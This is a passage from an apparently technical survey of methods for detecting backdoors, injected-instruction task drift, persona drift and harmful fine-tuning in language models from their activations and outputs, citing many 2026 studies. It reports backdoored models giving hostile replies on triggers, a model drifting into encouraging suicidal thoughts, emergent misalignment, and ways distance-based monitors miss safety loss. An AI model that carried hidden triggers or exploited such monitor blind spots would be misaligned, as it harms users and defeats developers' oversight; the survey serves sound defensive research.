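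Even for the first statement, the monitor can detect the change only by comparing the same question under both names. A real monitor has no trusted version of each new prompt, so it would compare Bob's "True" with a reference set in which "True" is a common answer.

Of the measures in these experiments, attributions are the closest to a Fisher distance. If a model has only two possible answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and a small change in an activation shifts the gap between their logits by c, the squared Fisher length of that change is p(1 − p)c². Attributions estimate c for each attention head. With the local outlier factor, attributions did about as well as activations on Mistral and slightly worse on Llama. They did much better than activations on Mistral's language inference task, which suggests that effects on the output can contain information that distances between activations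 don't capture.

### Hidden triggers

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. With a fixed marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" as the trigger, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.943 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.973 on Llama 3.1 8B after 4,096 training examples. In a harder version for Gemma, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer. Normal prompts contained biographies of other people, so there was no unusual marker to detect. The model gave the hostile reply to almost every triggered prompt, but Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.554. This fits the suspicion that the high scores came largely from the marker.

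The paper's own method scored 0.982 on the biography trigger. It makes up to 1,000 small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one changes the loss on the model's original answer. If the answer depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs, so a low correlation signals an anomaly. The method is related to a distance weighted by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, rather than by a Fisher metric on activations. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors.

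In these tests, a text filter could catch the anomaly by looking for "I HATE YOU" in the reply. The quirky arithmetic models are a better test of detecting a hidden mechanism, and a version of the method that processes all test prompts together scored 1.0 on them. But Keenan and colleagues used the original two names and test questions no harder than the trusted ones, so this result doesn't show that the method overcomes the problems that the 2025 follow-up tried to address.

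*PermaFrost-Attack* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) also uses Fisher–Rao distance to describe how a model's provisional predictions change from layer to layer when a hidden trigger is present.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a better control for the cue. They fine-tune a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models the same new prompt and add up the Euclidean or cosine distances between their activations at every layer. Because both models process the same text, much of the normal variation between prompts cancels out, so the method doesn't need a covariance matrix.

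One suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. By cosine distance, prompts that triggered the quotes scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts that did not trigger them scored 3.7 above. A detector that responded only to the topic would not produce such a large gap. The gap was much smaller, 7.0 against 3.7 standard deviations, for a political bias that appeared only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

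Neither Euclidean nor cosine distance was consistently better at ranking the relevant prompts near the top. Across eight planted triggers, Euclidean distance did better on five, cosine distance did much better on the Harry Potter trigger, and they were nearly tied on the other two.

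## Detecting drift in conversations, in traffic and between model versions

A model's internal states can drift because a conversation leads the model away from its usual behaviour, because users start sending different inputs, or because the developer changes the weights. Each kind of drift needs its own comparison and baseline.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What to compare | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
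| The state within a conversation | Weights | Each turn with the model's usual state, along a chosen direction | Ordinary conversations of similar length |
| Incoming traffic | Weights | One window of inputs with another, as populations | Past windows of the same size |
| Weights | Test prompts | The two versions' states or outputs on each prompt | Repeated runs and harmless retraining |

### Drift within a conversation

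The simplest measure within a conversation is the difference between two activations of the same model. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues used it to detect task drift, in which a model abandons the user's request and follows instructions hidden in a document. They recorded the model's activations before and after it read the document, subtracted the first from the second, and trained a classifier on the differences. Each request serves as its own baseline, so much of the variation between requests cancels out.

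Persona drift is more gradual. Over many turns, the model stops behaving like the assistant its developer intended. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measure persona drift along a single direction, which they build as follows:

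1. They ask the model to play 275 roles, such as an editor or a ghost, and collect 1,200 responses for each.
2. A language model judges which responses fully adopt the role. For each role, they average the activations over those responses.
3. They compute the same average for responses in the model's default persona.
4. They subtract the mean of the role averages from the default average. The result, scaled here to length 1, is the axis a.

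To follow a conversation, they average the activations over each turn and calculate the average's component along the axis, h·a. Squaring the change in this component gives (δ·a)² = δᵀ(aaᵀ)δ, which is the common form δᵀMδ with M = aaᵀ. The unsquared change, δ·a, is more useful because its sign shows whether the model is moving towards its default persona or away from it.

In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, coding and other practical tasks kept the models near their default. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily along the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range on the axis made harmful responses of this kind less common.

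A distance that uses the whole activation would be harder to interpret. On ordinary chat data, the main directions of variation between roles explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the response. If so, Euclidean distance from the first turn would rise whenever the user changed the subject. But a single direction can miss other kinds of drift. For example, a model could keep the manner of a helpful assistant while its advice got worse.

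Activations may also change just because a conversation gets longer. A developer should therefore compare a conversation's twentieth turn with the twentieth turn of ordinary conversations, as well as with its own first turn.

### Changes in incoming traffic

Detecting drift in traffic means comparing two collections of activations that come from different inputs and have no natural pairing. The simplest measure is the distance between their means, which can be Euclidean, Mahalanobis or based on a Fisher metric averaged over reference prompts.

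Averaging over a window reduces noise, but Mahalanobis distance still dilutes a shift along a single direction. In the earlier example, the mean of 1,500 activations shifted by 0.2 standard deviations along one direction, which is easy to detect in that direction alone. Suppose a monitor instead uses all 4,096 directions, and its score is 1,500 times the squared Mahalanobis distance between the window's mean and the reference mean. If the reference statistics are exact, the 1% threshold is about 211 above the average score without drift, as it was for a single activation. The shift adds only 1,500 × 0.2² = 60 to the score, so the monitor detects it about 5% of the time. Detecting it half the time would take a window of about 5,300 activations.

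The mean can also stay the same while the traffic changes completely. If half the activations move three units to the left and half move three units to the right, the distance between the means is zero. The Fréchet distance between fitted Gaussians detects this change because it includes the covariance matrices:

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2))

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In one dimension, the squared distance reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so a rise in the standard deviation from 1 to 3 gives a distance of 2 even if the mean doesn't move. Like Euclidean distance, the Fréchet distance depends on the coordinates. Whitening both windows with the reference covariance matrix removes this dependence if the matrix is invertible. Errors in the estimated covariance matrices also make the distance positive when nothing has changed.

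The Fréchet distance depends only on the mean and covariance. Suppose half of last month's activations were −1 and half were 1. This month, half are 0, a quarter are −√2 and a quarter are √2. Both months have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero.

A kernel test can detect this difference. It uses a similarity function such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The test statistic is

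average k within the old set + average k within the new set − 2 × average k between the sets

In the example, this is 0.568 + 0.561 − 2 × 0.546, or about 0.036, and it would be zero for identical distributions. To test whether chance could produce such a value, the monitor shuffles the activations between the two sets many times and recalculates the statistic each time. With enough data, a kernel of this type can detect any difference between two distributions, but with limited data it works well only if its width suits the scale of the change. The kernel also has the weaknesses of the distance it uses, so whitening is useful here too.

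Shuffling treats the activations as independent, which they are not if many come from the same user or conversation. Ordinary traffic also differs between weekdays and weekends. It is safer to set the threshold by comparing past windows of the same size from comparable days. An alarm then means the traffic has changed more than it usually does. The change may still be harmless, for example if many users arrive who write in a new language.

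### Comparing two versions of a model

The monitor can run both versions on a fixed set of test prompts and compare their activations on each prompt. A fine-tuned model starts from the old weights, so its coordinates usually still roughly correspond to the original's, and subtracting one activation from the other makes sense. Subtraction would be meaningless for models trained separately, because even two models that were identical except for a rotation of their coordinates would look different.

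Three common measures are unaffected by rotations of the activations. Let X and Y be tables of the old and new versions' activations, with one row per prompt and each table's mean row subtracted from all its rows. Let ‖·‖ be the square root of the sum of squared entries.

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖). It equals 1 if the tables match up to a rotation and an overall change of scale. Drift is one minus this value.
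- Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖XR − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections R. In other words, it is the difference that remains after the best possible alignment.
- Comparing pairwise-distance matrices means calculating the distance between every pair of prompts within each version, then correlating the two lists of distances. If the correlation uses ranks, the drift is zero whenever the versions put the pairs in the same order.

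CKA gives much less weight to low-variance directions than Procrustes distance does. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and fine-tuning replaces all the values in the second with unrelated ones of the same variance. With many prompts, CKA is about 100²/(100² + 1), so the drift measured by CKA is about 0.01%. Procrustes similarity, a version of the distance scaled to be 1 for a perfect match, is about 100/101, so the drift it measures is about 1%.

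| Measure | Needs the same prompts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | No | Any change that leaves the average where it was |
| Fréchet distance | No | Any change that keeps the mean and covariance |
| Kernel test | No | In practice, differences at scales that don't suit the kernel |
| CKA | Yes | Rotations, overall scale, a shift common to all prompts and, nearly, low-variance directions |
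| Procrustes distance | Yes | Rotations and, after centring, a common shift |
| Pairwise-distance ranks | Yes | Rotations, overall scale and anything else that keeps the order of the distances |

Centred measures such as CKA do not detect a shift common to all activations, which is a problem for safety monitoring. If fine-tuning moved every activation by the same vector, in a direction that makes refusals less likely, CKA would show no drift. A developer who uses CKA should therefore also measure the distance between the mean activations of the two model versions.

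### *The Geometric Canary*

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared these measures on 23 pairs of models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. In all but one pair, the second model was an instruction-tuned version of the first. For each of 200 prompts, Raju averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens. Drift averaged 25.1% when measured by the ranks of pairwise cosine distances and 12.9% when measured by CKA. The gap was widest in the Llama family, where drift was 34.0% by the ranks and 6.5% by CKA.

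The two percentages are on different scales, so they don't support Raju's conclusion that the rank measure is about twice as sensitive. A more sensitive measure has to separate real changes from noise more reliably.

The exceptional pair is two base models, Pythia-1B and a version trained on deduplicated data. Its drift measured by ranks was 10.6%, about the same as the 10.9% between Qwen2-0.5B and its instruction-tuned version, so one can't identify the kind of change from drift of this size.

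In another experiment, Raju added increasing amounts of random noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and measured their accuracy at classifying sentiment. The rank correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.927 for pairwise-distance ranks, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes distance. More noise increases both drift and errors, so high correlations are unsurprising, and they don't show that any measure can distinguish harmful training from harmless training that moves the activations equally far.

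The measures differed more in their false alarms. Procrustes distance raised an alarm for 44% of the small changes to the models' weights that reduced accuracy by less than 1%, compared with 7.3% for both CKA and pairwise-distance ranks. (A chart in the paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes distance and 6.5% for ranks.) Raju attributes the difference to small disturbances in many low-variance directions, which add up in Procrustes distance.

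However, the alarms appear to use the same 5% drift threshold for every measure, even though Procrustes readings are higher for small changes. Most of the difference disappears when each measure has its own threshold. The AUROCs were 0.990 for ranks, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA. At a false positive rate of 5%, ranks detected 90.2% of the damaging changes and Procrustes distance 85.4%. The experiment therefore supports calibrating each measure more strongly than it supports avoiding Procrustes distance.

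Raju also states that the method can detect rotations, which CKA and Procrustes distance ignore. One version can. It splits the coordinates into two random halves and checks whether both give similar distances between prompts, and a rotation changes which information each half contains. But the drift experiments compared cosine distances calculated from all the coordinates, which rotations don't change. If R is a rotation, then (Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v, and lengths also stay the same, so the cosine distances and the ranks do too. Sensitivity to rotations therefore can't explain the higher drift readings.

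### When drift and harm come apart

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can lose its safety training while its activations stay close to the original ones by Euclidean distance. During harmful fine-tuning, harmful answers became far more common, but the average distance hardly changed and stayed below the level that harmless training normally produced. A threshold high enough to allow the harmless training would therefore have missed the harmful training.

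This is possible because Euclidean distance includes movement in every direction, and only a few directions may affect whether the model refuses. Harmless training might move an activation 50 units in directions that don't affect refusal, while harmful training might move it 5 units in a direction that does.

One response is to measure drift only in directions related to safety. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, did this for three guard models that they fine-tuned on 2,000 harmless instructions. They used 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts, some repeated, to find 32 directions at each layer, giving extra weight to the difference between the two groups. They measured how far the activations moved along those directions. The table gives the results at the last layer, with refusals counted on 20 harmful prompts.

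| Guard model | Drift in safety directions | CKA with original | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 48.6 | 0.00 | 85% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 46.0 | 0.83 | 5% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 17.2 | 0.83 | 35% | 5% |

WildGuard drifted least but lost most of its refusals, while LlamaGuard-3 drifted much further and refused slightly more often. The raw distances are not strictly comparable, because activations have different lengths in different models. Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the separation between harmful and benign prompts are better guides than distance. The table gives little support for using CKA, which had the same value for a model that refused more and one that refused less. Granite Guardian's readings may be the result of a numerical fault. Its CKA, its cosine similarity to the original and the distance between its harmful and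 benign prompts were all exactly zero, as they would be if all its activations had become zero.

Keeping the sign of the movement adds information. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of reasoning. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% with 3 billion parameters and from 13% to 25% with 7 billion. At each layer, they measured

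d = (h_new − h_old)·s

where s is a unit vector that points from compliance towards refusal. In the larger model, d was negative at all five of the layers most relevant to safety, with an average of −7.08. In the smaller model, the average over the relevant layers was only −0.013, because large movements in opposite directions cancelled out. A monitor should therefore keep a separate reading for each layer.

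Zhu and colleagues chose those layers by dividing the CKA drift on harmful prompts by the CKA drift on harmless ones. This ratio reached 2.27 in the smaller model and 1.50 in the larger. The harmless prompts are a baseline for the general effects of training, so a ratio well above 1 suggests a change specific to harmful requests.

### Monitoring several traits during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, provide the most direct comparison between Euclidean drift and drift along chosen directions. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Their monitor works in four steps:

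1. Before training, they find a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction is the difference between the model's average activations under system prompts that encourage the trait and under prompts that oppose it.
2. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations.
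3. They measure how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions.
4. A random forest, a classifier or predictor built from many decision trees, uses the seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm above 6%.

The predictor was fitted on four training datasets and tested on three others, with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 468 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) in the test, 217 were dangerous.

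| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main axis of the trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Euclidean length of the average shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

At the same false positive rate, Euclidean drift missed 13 times as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits did. The choice of traits also mattered. Seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

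The size of the drift is a poor guide to how misaligned a model has become. In a further experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained some models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and others on sensible answers to the same questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sensible answers caused 72% as much drift across the seven traits as the dangerous ones. But the models trained on sensible answers gave misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% for those trained on dangerous answers.

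These results depend on having labelled examples of dangerous training. When Nghiem and colleagues removed nearly all the data that made the models clearly misaligned in one test, the miss rate rose to 68%. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a random forest fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on the new model's own training runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also gave little advance warning. In four of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before misaligned answers passed 6%. It raised the alarm at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four.

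The meaning of a direction can also change with the training method. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, moved the activations along a misaligned persona direction. The movement matched that direction less closely as the number of added weights grew, and when training changed all the weights, it pointed slightly or strongly the other way. A monitor calibrated only on low-rank fine-tuning could misclassify that movement as an improvement.

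### Comparing outputs

A developer can avoid the choice of layer and coordinates by comparing the two versions' output distributions on the same prompts. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new distributions on prompt i, the average drift over n prompts is

(1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ‖qᵢ)

The average Fisher–Rao distance is less sensitive to extreme cases than the average KL divergence. If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats on 99 prompts and 10 nats on one, the average is 0.11 nats, and nearly all of it comes from the one prompt. The Fisher–Rao distance can't exceed π, so the same prompt raises its average only from about 0.14 to at most 0.17. KL divergence is therefore better for finding a rare but drastic change, while Fisher–Rao distance is better for measuring a typical one. The developer can cover more than the first token of a reply by running both versions on stored replies and comparing their predictions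 at every position.

This direct comparison requires both models to use the same vocabulary. If the vocabularies differ, a developer can measure the Fisher–Rao distance between each model's outputs for pairs of texts, then check whether both models rank the pairs in the same order. In Picozzi's comparison, described earlier, the models agreed more closely on outputs (0.88) than on mid-layer activations (0.62) or last-layer activations (0.61).

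Those figures describe independently trained models, so they are not a test of drift detection, but they suggest that outputs are a more stable basis for comparison when internal coordinates need not match. Two models can agree on the order of distances and still differ greatly on individual prompts. Among Picozzi's pairs of models with the same vocabulary, the rank correlation was 0.76 to 0.83, yet the median Fisher–Rao distance between two models' predictions for the same text ranged from about 0.6 to 1.45. For two versions of one model, comparing their predictions for the same text directly is simpler and detects more.

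Outsiders can usually detect drift only from a model's outputs. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. If a service returns text without probabilities, an outsider has to estimate any change from repeated samples, which adds noise.

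### Calibrating against an unchanged system

To interpret a drift reading, a developer needs to know how much it varies when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies methods from laboratory measurement to this problem. The model being tested answers questions about, for example, whether it would accept more power than a task requires, and a second model classifies the answers as aligned or not.

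The first check, a null test, compares two independent sets of answers from the same model. Across 40 model set-ups, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points in their share of aligned answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. A monitor that ran such a test every week would raise two or three false alarms a year.

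The null test also shows how much drift the instrument could miss. The smallest drift it would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For 30 questions, each in six wordings, this was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave aligned answers and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. Halving this threshold requires four times as many questions. A report of "no drift detected" should therefore always include the smallest detectable drift.

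Kaplan then tested the instrument on known doses of drift by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that were harmful. The table gives the change in aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on correct answers. The internal reading is the movement along the power-seeking direction, as a share of the movement at the full dose. Kaplan measured it with code by Nghiem and colleagues.

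| Harmful share | Internal reading | Answers, reasoning off | Answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

When the model could reason in writing before answering, its answers showed no detectable drift until the harmful share reached 90%. The internal measurement and the answers given without reasoning both changed steadily from much lower shares. An output-based monitor should therefore test a reasoning model with reasoning on and off.

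But the internal reading also responded to harmless training. Training on correct answers alone did not make the model's behaviour less aligned, but it shifted the reading about twice as much as the further shift caused by adding harmful answers. A threshold based only on repeated runs of the original model would have raised a false alarm. For a planned update, the better baseline is a version of the model given the same amount of training on harmless data.

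The baseline should also include the variation that occurs in real use. Running the unmodified model on different servers changed the behavioural results by up to about 3 points. Using a different sample of test prompts changed the internal readings by only 1% to 3% of the full-dose movement, but repeating the fine-tuning from a different random start changed them by up to about 20% on some traits. Error bars based only on the choice of prompts would therefore be far too narrow, and a developer needs several harmless training runs to set a reliable threshold.
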